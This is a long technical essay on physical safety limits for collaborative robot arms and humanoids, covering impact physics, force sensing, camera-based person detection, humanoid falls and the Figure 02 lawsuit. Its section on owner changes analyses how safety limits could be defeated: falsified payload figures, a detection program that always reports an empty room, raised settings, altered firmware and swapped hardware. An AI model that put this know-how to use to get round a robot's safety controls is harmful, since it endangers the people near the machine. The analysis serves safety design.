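A dangerous failure does not necessarily injure anyone. An arm whose speed monitoring has failed might work for years without going too fast if its software is careful, but a hostile program could make it move dangerously within seconds. Category 2 has a further weakness because its design generally assumes that tests happen far more often than the safety function has to act, and a hostile program could breach the limit as often as it managed to restart the arm.

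A better component does not make up for a poor one in the same safety function. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a single stop function that needs both the robot's stop, rated PL b, and the gripper's stop, rated PL c. If the exact failure rates are unknown, the combined function reaches only PL b. Someone who uses a Class I arm for a hazardous task, such as one with a sharp tool, may therefore need to add a better safety function outside the robot.

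The calculated rates cover random hardware faults, such as a broken encoder or a shorted transistor. They measure little of the risk from programming errors, which ISO 13849-1 addresses with rules for writing and testing safety software. Two processors that run the same faulty program will produce the same wrong result, so comparing their results would not reveal the error. Some designers reduce this risk by using different processors and programs in the two channels. Leveson and Turner would probably still object to treating such a design as certain to work, because they think there will always be another bug.

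### Too late for the first blow

Even a safety controller that never fails cannot soften most impacts after they begin. In the two-mass model from the section on contact limits, the flesh compresses like a spring, and the force peaks a quarter of the way through one cycle of its vibration:

```
time to peak force = (π/2) √(m/k)
```

Here m is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, and k is the stiffness of the flesh. For the chest and a 15-kilogram robot, the formula gives the 33 milliseconds from the earlier example. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forehead an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms and a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre. When a 4-kilogram robot hits the forehead, the force peaks after about 6 milliseconds.

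| Body part | Time to peak, 4 kg robot (ms) | Time to peak, 15 kg robot (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead, free to recoil | 6 | 7 |
| Face, free to recoil | 8 | 11 |
| Chest, free to recoil | 19 | 33 |
| Hand, clamped | 11 | 22 |
| Chest, clamped | 20 | 38 |

The robot's speed does not appear in the formula, so a slower arm hits less hard but gives the safety controller no more time to react. In the overspeed example, the controller needed 10 milliseconds to cut the power and the brakes took another 50 to close. Every peak in the table would have passed by then. Cutting the power could still stop the motor from pushing before some of the later peaks, but the arm would keep most of its speed.

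If a system takes 100 milliseconds to react, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres before it begins to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 200 milliseconds and 10 centimetres. Because of this delay, DGUV advises that force or torque monitoring normally needs safe speed monitoring as well, so that the robot can stop in time.

Limits on stopping time and distance restrict the robot's speed before it needs to stop. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* gives the example of a 300-millisecond stopping time limit, which keeps the arm slow enough to stop within that time. If the arm could brake steadily at 5 metres per second squared, its top speed would be 1.5 metres per second. A heavier load or an outstretched arm would reduce the braking rate and therefore the permitted speed. Hartmann and colleagues list both limits among the functions that ISO 10218-1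 added in 2025.

Force monitoring is more useful against clamping, because the motor may press harder for as long as the arm keeps moving. Stopping the motor prevents the force from rising further, but it may not free the person. After the UR20's force function stops the arm, the arm normally backs off a little. Universal Robots says the standard controller makes this movement, which isn't part of the safety function. If an owner's program omits the movement, the brakes could hold the arm against a trapped hand until someone moves the arm away.

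### Measuring force and estimating it

A robot can measure contact force with a dedicated sensor or estimate it from the current in its motors. Many sensors use strain gauges, thin conductors whose resistance changes as the metal beneath them bends. A sensor at the wrist can measure a push on the gripper fairly accurately but cannot detect a person's arm trapped behind the robot's elbow. A sensor beneath the base detects contact anywhere on the arm, but the controller must subtract the forces from the arm's own weight and movement. Torque sensors between the gears and the links avoid most errors from gear friction, but each joint needs one. A touch-sensitive skin locates contact directly, but only on the parts of the robot it covers.

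Estimating force from current needs less extra hardware, because the drive already measures the current. Multiplying it by the torque constant and the gear ratio gives the motor's torque at the joint. The controller then subtracts the torque that goes into friction, gravity and acceleration and attributes the remainder to contact:

```
contact torque = N k I − friction − gravity − acceleration
```

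The result is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in any of them can matter. Suppose the friction estimate for the half-metre arm is wrong by 3 newton-metres, a tenth of the motor's maximum. The force estimate is then off by 6 newtons at the tip, which is tolerable, but by 30 newtons at 10 centimetres from the shoulder. Friction changes with temperature, wear and the direction of movement. When a joint with high gearing stands still, friction can also absorb an outside push completely, leaving the motor current unchanged.

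A wrong figure for the weight of the load causes another error. If the controller assumes the gripper is holding 2 kilograms when it is empty, the gravity term is off by about 20 newtons at the gripper. This is normally a nuisance that causes false stops or delays real ones. But if the safety controller takes the payload figure from the ordinary robot program, a hostile owner could enter a false one to hide some of the arm's push. The safety controller should either store its own figure or assume the worst load the arm might carry.

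Direct sensors also drift with temperature, and an overloaded sensor can read too low, as happened in the Therac-25. A safety controller can treat a reading at the end of the sensor's range as a fault and stop. Whichever method the designer chooses, a single sensor whose failure would go unnoticed is not enough for PL d with category 3. Two sensors can check each other, or a current-based estimate can check a torque sensor.

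No choice of sensor removes the problem of the first blow, as DLR's head-impact tests showed.

### Systems that look for people

To react to a blow in time, a safety system must act before contact. In 2026, several companies announced safety systems that detect people and change what a robot is allowed to do. NVIDIA (2026) launched one, Halos for Robotics, in June. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was the first company to adopt parts of it.

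The system runs on a computing module with a main part that runs AI models and a smaller, separate part, called a safety island, that has its own power, clocks and connections. In a design that NVIDIA calls "outside-in", cameras in the building send images to an AI model that detects and tracks people. Other software combines the results from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late. A simple program on the safety island then decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safety functions.

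NVIDIA gives the example of a driverless forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's sensors may mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, causing it to slow sharply or stop. When the external cameras show nobody in the loading area, the safety island switches off the forklift's onboard safety system while the forklift is inside the trailer. It switches the system back on when a worker enters the area. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, has inspected the safety concept.

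The AI model may fail on images unlike those it was trained on, for example when a lamp goes out or steam covers a lens. NVIDIA therefore adds a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images. If the monitor detects any of these, the safety island restores the robot's onboard safety functions.

Other systems put the sensors on the robot. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes an unfenced arm that detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. The company says all of the arm's safety functions meet PL d and it can move at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed, the arm would travel one metre during a delay of 100 milliseconds, which is more than its reach of 90 centimetres, so it has to slow down well before a person comes close. The company also hopes to use the technology in humanoids.

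Existing arms can also respond to a separate person detector. The UR20 can switch to a second, lower set of limits when it receives an external signal, but the switch may take up to half a second. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6, the gap between them shrinks by 1.3 metres in that time. The system therefore has to detect the person from at least 1.3 metres away, plus the distance by which the gap shrinks while the detector processes its images.

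### The case for fixed limits and the case for detection

With a fixed limit, an arm has to move as slowly in an empty room as in a crowded one. In Zanella and colleagues' calculations for the Panda arm, reliable detection allowed more than ten times the worst-case speed. That difference could decide whether a warehouse robot is worth buying. Detection can also prevent contact that a fixed limit would only make less painful.

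Humanoids have further reasons to use it. They lift heavy objects and hand them to people, so low force limits would rule out much of their work. Cutting power to a walking robot may make it fall, so stopping early is also valuable. According to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*, external cameras can help a robot slow down for people around blind corners, whom its own sensors cannot see.

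The argument for fixed limits is that they depend on much less than a camera system with a learned model does. An encoder measures the arm's own movement, so its readings don't depend on the lighting or on whether a nearby person is standing, crawling or hidden under a blanket. A designer can list the ways an encoder fails and build a check for each, but nobody can make a comparable list for the camera system, because its errors depend on what is in front of it.

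Suppose a person approaches a robot ten times an hour, and each missed detection is dangerous. To stay below the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that ISO 10218-1 sets for random failures, the system may miss only one approach in about 23 million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take some 68 million approaches without a miss. A model that misses one in 100,000 would fail about 225 times too often. Several independent cameras could lower the rate, but they may all fail together in smoke or poor light. Standards bodies are still working on how to judge AI in safety functions, and NVIDIA describes the relevant specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as upcoming.

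Keeping the safety computer separate is also harder when it has to respond to the robot's surroundings. Amit Goel of NVIDIA told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and in detail. In NVIDIA's outside-in design, the isolated safety island makes the final decision, but it relies on events reported by a large AI program that runs outside the island. If an owner replaced that program with one that always reported an empty room, the safety island would receive well-formed but false information. Encrypting the camera links would not prevent this, because the program would falsify the information after the images arrived. The monitor might detect a discrepancy, but its published purpose is to catch poor images and lost connections, not deliberate deception.

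If detection can only lower the robot's speed from a fixed maximum that is already safe for contact, a person it misses may be startled or bruised. The robot can go much faster only if detection can raise that maximum, but then a missed person could be hit with all the speed and force the hardware allows. By the ISO formula, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms moving at 10 metres per second would hit the chest of a person who is free to move with roughly 3,000 newtons, more than ten times the limit, although the formula is unreliable at forces that high. A designer could allow the higher speed only behind a locked gate with its own hardware switch, and keep the lower fixed limit wherever people can walk in.

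## Which limits an owner can change, and what it takes

The earlier sections assumed an owner who controls all the ordinary software but leaves the safety controller and the hardware alone. An owner who is willing to change those too can eventually raise or remove any limit that protects people. Depending on the limit, this might take anything from a few keystrokes or a password to a new gearbox.

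### Four kinds of change

Limits in ordinary software are the easiest to change because the owner already controls that software. Changing the safety controller's settings requires authorised access, usually a password. Some safety limits have no user-accessible setting, so removing them means altering the controller's firmware (its built-in program) or its wiring. Changing an inherent limit means changing a physical part, such as a motor, gear, spring or power supply.

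| Kind of change | Limits it can remove | Can other owners copy it as a file? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | The guardrail's refusals, speed settings in the motion controller, torque caps in a hobby servo's memory, collision detection in the robot's main program | Yes |
| Safety settings, with authorised access | Speed, force, power and momentum limits in the safety controller, limits on stopping time and distance | Often, but each owner needs access |
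| Safety firmware or wiring | Factory-set limits such as the UR20's joint torque limit, the comparison between two processors, safe torque off, stop signals from gates or touch-sensitive skins | Firmware perhaps, wiring no |
| Physical parts | The motor's maximum torque and speed, the gear ratio, the arm's weight, fixed slip clutches, balancing springs, padding, fuses | No, only instructions or part designs |

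The effort required varies a lot within each row. Removing foam padding is a hardware change that may take minutes, while altering safety firmware might take an expert months.

A limit is only as hard to remove as the easiest change that defeats it. The Delft arm's balancing springs, for example, are physical parts, but software could readjust them.

### Arms that are stronger than their settings

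Cobots are industrial arms sold for work near people. Most can move faster or push harder than their safety settings normally allow, so anyone with access to those settings can make the arm more dangerous without replacing any parts.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of 2,250 collisions between three robots and a force meter. One robot was Universal Robots' UR10e, a 33.5-kilogram arm with four preset groups of safety limits. The table compares its second-strictest preset with its loosest, and includes the default and highest settings for another manufacturer's cobot, from Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters*.

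| Limit | UR10e, second-strictest preset | UR10e, loosest preset | Hyundai, default | Hyundai, highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool speed (m/s) | 0.75 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Tool force (N) | 120 | 250 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Power (W) | 200 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Momentum (kg·m/s) | 10 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |

Switching the UR10e from the stricter preset to the loosest one doubles the permitted force and raises the permitted speed almost sevenfold. At the higher speed, the arm would have 44 times as much kinetic energy. It may also take up to 1 second and 2 metres to stop, compared with 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres.

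The highest settings do not show what an arm can physically do. *UR10e technical details* (2020), a data sheet, lists a typical tool speed of 1 metre per second and a maximum shoulder speed of 120 degrees per second. At the arm's full reach of 1.3 metres, the shoulder alone could move the tip at about 2.7 metres per second, so several joints would have to move together to reach 5 metres per second.

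An unloaded UR10e has an effective mass of about 15 kilograms by ISO's estimate, the same as the heavier robot in the contact tables. At 2.7 metres per second, the formula gives a force of about 1,400 newtons on the chest of a person who is free to move, five times the 280-newton limit. At the stricter preset's 0.75 metres per second, the force would still be about 390 newtons. Universal Robots' *e-Series Software Handbook* (2025) describes the preset values as suggestions that do not replace a risk assessment.

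The speed setting has the most effect on the force of an impact. Svarny and colleagues compared the two presets on a fixed force meter at the same speeds, 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second, which were too low for either preset's speed limit to apply. The stricter preset reduced the peak force by only about 7%. How an installer connects a safety device can matter more than the preset, because it determines which stop the device triggers. With the loosest preset, a touch-sensitive skin cut the peak force by 56% when it triggered the arm's emergency stop, but by only 10% when it triggered a milder stop.

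For clamping, the most important setting is the one that stops the motors from pushing. The same study included the LBR iiwa, a 22-kilogram KUKA arm with a torque sensor in every joint. With both its torque monitoring and the skin's stop signal switched off, collisions exceeded 500 newtons, the top of the meter's range, even at low speeds. The clamped formula gives a peak of only about 170 newtons for a blow from this arm at 0.2 metres per second. The motors kept pushing and probably supplied much of the rest.

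Manufacturers have reasons to make arms stronger and faster than their settings allow. In an arm without balancing springs, the motors must hold up the arm as well as its load. The same model may also work behind a fence, where speed is valuable. Universal Robots' *Force Limits* recommends the least restrictive force limits that the risk assessment permits, so that the joints can use more torque when they need it. A manufacturer could still cap the settings at a lower level that users cannot change. Raising a limit above that cap would then require changing the firmware instead of entering a password.

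### Passwords and checksums

On Universal Robots' arms, a person must enter a safety password before changing the limits. The arm powers down during the change and can restart only after the person applies the new values. The screen then displays the whole safety configuration for them to check and confirm. Doosan Robotics' *Robot Limits Setting* describes a similar password for changing safety limits. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* covers a separate safety board with its own password.

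A password can keep machine operators and visitors from changing the limits, but it does little to restrain the owner, who may have chosen it. If a Universal Robots arm has no safety password yet, the screen shows a prompt to create one. According to the handbook, the integrator who installs the robot in a factory is responsible for keeping unauthorised people out of the safety settings.

The password and the confirmation step also make it harder for a model to raise the limits by itself. This protection depends on the software that enforces it, and researchers have shown that unauthorised people could alter the safety settings on some robots.

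A *checksum*, a short code that the robot calculates from its safety settings, helps people notice when those settings change. Changing a setting almost always changes the code. Universal Robots displays a four- or eight-digit checksum in the corner of the control screen and recommends that operators' manuals tell people to check it before they work near the arm. A random change would leave a good four-digit checksum the same at most about once in 10,000 times.

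This works only if somebody knows the correct checksum and looks at the current one. A worker who wrote down the correct checksum could discover that a colleague had raised the speed limit overnight. The checksum would not prevent the change, and an owner who made it could give everyone the new checksum. The robot calculates the checksum from the safety settings alone, so it also stays the same if someone fits a sharper gripper or removes padding.

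### The parameter and cybersecurity clauses

ISO 10218-1:2025 has rules for both safety settings and unauthorised access. Clause 5.3.5 covers the parameters of safety functions, such as a stored speed limit. Hartmann and colleagues report that it sets principles for configuring them and requires ways to verify them, including checksums and identifiers. Programmable safety limits, which the 2011 edition listed among a robot's optional features, are now part of the standard design requirements.

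Clause 5.1.16, on cybersecurity, is new. It requires manufacturers to assess the threats to a robot, secure its communication interfaces and provide a way to authenticate users. If the assessment finds that a threat could make the robot unsafe, they must also encrypt communication. Clause 7.5.11 requires the instruction handbook to describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the organisational measures that users need to take. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as they affect the safety of industrial robots.

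These clauses help protect against a stranger on the factory network or an employee who isn't authorized to change the limits, but they protect much less against the owner, who has legitimate access. The scope of ISO's *Robotics* covers intended use and some misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Raising a speed limit to finish work sooner might count as foreseeable misuse, but it is harder to argue that a deliberate attempt to hurt someone would.

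The related guidance covers hardware changes even less. The specification IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023), on security threats to safety control systems, focuses on intentional malicious acts but excludes deliberate hardware changes such as rewiring a safety system or exchanging its components. ISO's 2018 guidance on IT security for machine manufacturers also leaves out physical ways of defeating protective measures. A manufacturer could follow both documents without considering how easily an owner could replace a part.

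### Reliability against faults and against people

A safety function's performance level (PL) measures how reliably it enforces its limit, not how hard that limit is to change. The UR10e's data sheet lists 17 configurable safety functions and certification to PL d with a category 3 structure. If the owner raises the speed limit from 0.75 to 5 metres per second, the function still meets PL d and enforces the new limit just as reliably as the old one. Both channels of the safety controller use the new number, so comparing their results reveals no error.

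The failure rates behind a performance level describe random faults, so they don't predict how often owners will raise a limit. That depends on what owners hope to gain and how much trouble it takes, and a determined person can try again after a failed attempt.

Some specifications make this division explicit. The OPC Foundation, which develops standards for exchanging data between industrial machines, says in a safety specification that the document covers only functional safety and contains no measures against malicious attacks. Anyone who applies it must carry out a separate threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial cybersecurity.

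The skin that Svarny and colleagues tested, for example, is protected against faults. A small pump keeps each pad at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A collision raises the pressure and a leak lowers it, and either change triggers a stop, so a torn pad cannot fail unnoticed. Two separate safety channels carry the stop signal to the robot.

An owner can still run the robot without the skin. The third robot in the study, an ordinary industrial arm weighing about 255 kilograms, has no collision sensing of its own. With the skin's signal disabled, it would not stop before injuring someone. The team ran no clamped tests in that condition because a collision could have damaged the robot, the skin and the force meter.

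### Direct access to the motors

On many hobby arms, an owner can change the current or torque cap without a password. ROBOTIS and other servo makers document the cap as an ordinary value in the servo's memory, so if one program lowers it to prevent overheating, another can raise it again.

Some research arms let users command the joints directly. Franka's, for example, can take a new torque command for every joint a thousand times a second, which lets scientists test their own motion controllers. These commands bypass the manufacturer's motion planning, but not a separate safety controller if the arm has one.

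An owner can set a hobby arm's cap to its highest value, but the motor's strength still limits the force. A servo of the kind common in cheap arms might stall at about 3 newton-metres, which at the shoulder of a 0.3-metre arm gives 10 newtons at the tip. The UR10e's second-strictest preset allows 12 times as much. In this respect, a hobby arm with no protected settings may be safer than a cobot with a well-chosen password. Three centimetres from the joint, though, the same servo could press with 100 newtons.

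### Whether hardware changes deter owners

Few owners are likely to rebuild an arm to make it more dangerous. A stronger motor has to fit into the joint, and it may need a different drive, as well as gears and links that can withstand the extra torque. The owner could easily ruin an expensive machine, and buying a stronger robot would often be simpler.

Hardware changes are also hard to spread. Suppose an expert spends 200 hours working out a change to a robot's firmware, and each copy takes ten minutes to install. Across 1,000 robots, that averages about 22 minutes per robot, including the expert's time. If replacing a gearbox takes six hours, modifying 1,000 robots takes 6,000 hours, and every owner needs the parts and the skill to fit them.

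Safety settings are usually easy to copy. Universal Robots saves them as part of the robot's installation, and Epson's manual has instructions for backing them up and restoring them. A factory with 20 identical arms may need to work out its settings only once, but copying would also make it easier for an owner to loosen the limits on all 20.

Manufacturers can require firmware to carry a digital signature, so that the safety controller accepts only programs they have approved. An owner has to defeat the signature check to install anything else. But if someone finds a general way to do so, it may work on every robot of that model.

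Electric bicycles show that a market can develop for removing a speed limit. In the European Union, the motor on an ordinary e-bike must stop assisting the rider at 25 kilometres an hour. Sellers offer plug-in devices and software that get around this limit, and buyers don't need to understand how they work. This trade shows that some owners want more speed, but not how many. Robot arms are rarer and more varied than e-bikes, so a similar trade might be less profitable.

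In 2006, the German accident insurers' association, now part of DGUV, reported survey results suggesting that people had defeated more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least temporarily. Many of those devices were physical guards and switches. People evidently tamper with hardware when it slows their work and the change is easy. The survey is weaker evidence about motors and gears than about removable covers and gate switches, because fitting a stronger motor to a robot arm is much harder than defeating a switch on a guard.

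Replacing the power supply with a higher-voltage one may be the easiest way for an owner to make an arm's motors stronger. On a 12-volt supply, the 6-volt arm from the section on motors could press with about 100 newtons and move at 0.5 metres per second, twice the Class I thresholds. A cautious designer would therefore choose a motor and gears that stay within the thresholds at the highest voltage the drive can withstand, even if the arm is sold with a lower-voltage supply.

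## Humanoid and home robots

A safety controller can make a fixed arm safe by cutting its power and letting the brakes close, because the base still holds the arm up. A humanoid on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so it falls if they lose power. The energy of the fall comes from the robot's weight, so limits on motor force and speed don't reduce it.

### Why a standing humanoid needs power

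A robot can stand in place while its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is above the area between its feet or wheels. This area is small on a humanoid. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and the feet reach 12 centimetres in front of the ankles, a forward lean of about 8 degrees takes the centre of mass past the toes, and the robot must step or fall. Even at smaller angles, the ankle motors have to keep correcting because any lean grows by itself.

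How a humanoid robot falls depends on whether its joints are free or locked. If safe torque off leaves them free to turn, the knees and hips buckle and the robot collapses roughly where it stood. If brakes lock them, it topples stiffly, much like a pole pivoting on its lower end. On that approximation, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that starts with a lean of 5 degrees passes 8 degrees after about 0.4 seconds and hits the floor after about 1.3 seconds, with its head moving at roughly 7 metres per second. Automatic brakes protect people near a fixed arm, but on a humanoid they can extend the danger to anyone closer to the robot than its own height.

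Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, treat the risk to bystanders as the main difference between humanoids and cobots. A humanoid can injure someone it was not interacting with, whereas a cobot has to touch someone to hurt them, usually while doing its work. They add that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing.

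### The energy of a fall

The energy that a falling robot releases is its mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops:

```
E = m g h = 80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.75 m ≈ 590 J
```

An 80-kilogram humanoid about 1.8 metres tall, falling from standing until its centre of mass is about 15 centimetres above the floor, releases almost 1,900 times the 0.31 joules that a Class I arm carries at its limits. A drop of only 0.4 millimetres would release as much energy as the arm carries.

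Much of the fall's energy goes into the floor and the robot's own structure, but the small part absorbed by a person underneath can still exceed the ISO force limit. By the formula behind the ISO limits, a clamped chest reaches its 140-newton limit after absorbing about 0.4 joules. If 1% of the fall's energy went into the chest, the force would be around 540 newtons.

A robot that falls on someone also keeps pressing on them after the impact, and cutting its power cannot relieve the load. An 80-kilogram robot weighs 785 newtons, and if half of that rests on someone's chest, the load is almost three times the limit for sustained contact. Prather and Keller mention that a fallen humanoid might trap pets, toddlers or old people.

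Padding cannot absorb a fall of this size gently. An ideal cover that pushed back with a constant 280 newtons, the limit for a brief blow to the chest, would need to be more than 2 metres thick to absorb 590 joules. Most humanoids also have hardly any padding. Of the robots that Prather and Keller surveyed, all except those from the companies 1X and Clone had a hard outer surface of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

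The table compares robots of different sizes. The average comes from a database of more than 160 humanoid models that the study group used. The drops are estimated at about 42% of each robot's height. The weights and heights of the individual robots are approximate figures from their makers.

| Robot | Mass (kg) | Drop of centre of mass (m) | Energy of a fall (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in the example | 80 | 0.75 | 590 |
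| Average humanoid | 66 | 0.68 | 440 |
| 1X NEO, for homes | 30 | 0.70 | 210 |
| Unitree G1, for research and shows | 35 | 0.55 | 190 |
| ROBOTIS OP3, a small research robot | 3.5 | 0.21 | 7 |

An engineer can change only the mass and height in this formula, and making a robot smaller reduces both. If every dimension halves and the materials stay the same, the mass falls to an eighth and the height of the fall halves, so the energy falls to a sixteenth. A half-size version of the 80-kilogram humanoid would release about 37 joules, but it could not reach a kitchen worktop.

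A full-sized walking humanoid needs strong leg motors. To stand, the 80-kilogram robot must push against the floor with 785 newtons, nearly sixteen times the Class I force limit of 50 newtons. A robot whose legs stayed within that limit could weigh no more than about 5 kilograms. Any full-sized walking humanoid therefore has legs strong enough to hurt someone, even if its arms are weak.

### Kneeling, sitting and controlled collapse

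One option is to lower the robot before cutting the power. If it kneels and lowers its centre of mass to 40 centimetres, it loses two thirds of its 590 joules of potential energy, which the motors turn into heat or return to the battery. If it then tips over sideways, it still releases about 200 joules.

Kneeling takes perhaps a second or two, and the motors need power throughout. If the owner has replaced the ordinary software and the safety controller detects a violation, waiting 1.5 seconds for the motion controller to make the robot kneel gives a hostile program time to make it lunge or kick. If the safety controller cuts the power at once, the robot falls. A third option is to put the kneeling routine in the safety controller, which would then need data on the angle of every leg joint, the robot's tilt and where its feet touch the floor. That program would be much longer and harder to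 test than one that compares two speeds with a stored number.

Engineers can avoid part of this dilemma by making the motors resist movement. When a switch connects a motor's windings to each other, the motor acts as a brake. The falling robot turns the motor, which generates a current that opposes the motion. This needs no battery, so a relay that closes whenever power fails could trigger it. If the leg motors slowed the descent to half a metre per second, the 80-kilogram robot would reach the floor with 10 joules of kinetic energy. However, this braking cannot control the direction of the fall, so the robot could still topple to one side as its legs folded.

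Unitree's remote controls have a software-controlled damping mode, in which the joints resist movement and the robot sags to the ground. An owner's program could presumably omit or override this mode unless the drives enforce it separately.

Neura Robotics, a German company, says its two-legged, 80-kilogram (176-pound) 4NE1 robot is designed to fall inwards. Its founder, David Reger, told The Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a demolition. This would keep the fall close to the robot's feet, which would help someone standing a metre away but not a child holding its leg. A failed knee is also easier to handle than hostile software, because the rest of the control system still works to protect people.

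Agility unveiled its Digit 5 robot on 15 September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting is a better response than standing still because the robot has less far to fall. But the company describes the mechanism as software-based, and the robot has to detect the person before it sits. Digit 5 can carry about 23 kilograms, up from 16 for its predecessor. A 23-kilogram load held a metre above the floor adds another 220 joules to a fall.

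Neither company appears to have published independent tests of how often these manoeuvres succeed. The available independent evidence concerns other robots. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) records humanoids that lost control in August 2026 while preparing for two large robot events. Some crashed into barriers, while others thrashed about or broke at the waist. The OECD summary is AI-generated and gives no failure rate, and robots racing at a competition are under more strain than robots sorting parts. Still, the incidents show that current humanoids do not reliably go down in a controlled way.

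### Wheels and distance

The simplest way to keep a robot from falling is to build it without legs. Dexmate, a California company, mounts long arms on a wheeled base and puts the battery and electronics at the bottom. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told The Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall".

A wheeled home robot may be stable in normal use, but an owner's program could probably make it tip over. An 80-kilogram robot with wheels 60 centimetres apart and a centre of mass 40 centimetres up tips over when tilted by about 37 degrees. If lifting a heavy load raises its centre of mass to 80 centimetres, it tips at about 21 degrees, and braking at 3.7 metres per second squared would tip it on a level floor. A program could also drive it down a staircase. A hardware limit on how high the arms can lift a given weight would address the first hazard, and a gate at the top of the stairs would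 address the second, without relying on the software.

A wheeled robot can still collide with people. At 1 metre per second the robot has 40 joules of kinetic energy, and if it pins someone against a wall, it exceeds the chest limit at speeds above about 0.1 metres per second. Motors and gears can limit this speed, unlike the speed of a fall. On a flat floor, a wheeled robot with slow gearing therefore has the same kind of inherent limit as a slow arm.

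Keeping people out of the robot's reach works for either design, but it takes a lot of space. A robot that falls stiffly can hit anyone within a distance equal to its height, and if it stumbles forward a metre first, it could hit someone nearly 3 metres from where it lost its balance. Agility's older Digits have to work behind barriers partly for this reason. Claims Journal quotes Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, saying that a warehouse cannot put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. In a living room four metres wide, a person would usually have to leave the room to stay out of the robot's reach.

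Keeping people away from a robot is more practical where they have no reason to be present. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for mines, building sites and other hazardous places. Its chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that keeping a person away from toxic chemicals or heavy machinery can be a robot's greatest contribution to safety. That argument hardly applies in a home, where the robot has to work around people. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help old people out of bed, which needs far more force than the contact limits allow.

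### The Figure 02 lawsuit

The most serious public allegations about a humanoid's strength come from a dismissed employee. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Figure makes humanoids for factories and plans to sell them for homes.

The complaint says that Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 in July 2025. It says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. The complaint presents that figure as a measurement, and adds Gruendel's own estimate that the force was more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull.

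Both multiples are hard to interpret without the pain threshold used to calculate them. If Gruendel used the 65-newton contact limit for the face, twenty times that would be 1,300 newtons, which is twice the force that breaks an upper jaw. It is also well under half of the 3,500 newtons that DLR's light arm produced on a clamped forehead in simulation without breaking it. With a higher pain threshold, the same multiple could be enough to fracture a forehead. The claim is physically plausible for a robot of this size, but to check it, an outsider would need to know the force in newtons, the shape of the striking surface and the part of the head struck.

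The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee standing next to it. Gizmodo quotes the complaint as saying that the blow left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives the depth as three quarters of an inch, but Gizmodo's figure is more reliable because it comes from quoted text. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025), the complaint also alleges that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

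Gruendel also alleges the company dropped a project to certify the robot's emergency stop. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that the chief engineer allegedly had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. If these accounts are right, the company removed hardware protection from a machine whose motors could injure people and relied more on software to keep them safe.

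Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he received a pay rise and a good review weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025, and that the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*).

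The case seems to have had no ruling or settlement by early October 2026. The claims rest on California laws against retaliation, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary. One law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, and another presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of a complaint. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding how hard the robot hits, or against him even if his measurements were correct. The tests were on the Figure 02, not the Figure 03, the household model the company introduced in October 2025.

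### Incidents in 2026

Several humanoids hit people or objects in public in 2026. None of these incidents required a hostile owner, and in some the robot did what it was programmed to do.

In March, a humanoid dancing too close to a table at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, hit the table and knocked over food and utensils. It took three servers to pull the robot away by a strap on its neck, according to The American Bazaar, which reports that it was apparently an AgiBot X2. Staff eventually switched it off, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*.

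The restaurant told NBC News that the robot had not malfunctioned, although videos of the scene spread as evidence of a robot out of control. The movements were preprogrammed, and the robot was performing in a tighter space than usual. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) cites a local newspaper's report that an employee had chosen the energetic routine by mistake, which is compatible with the restaurant's account. A robot with a low force limit would have stopped or yielded when it hit the table, even if an employee had chosen the wrong routine.

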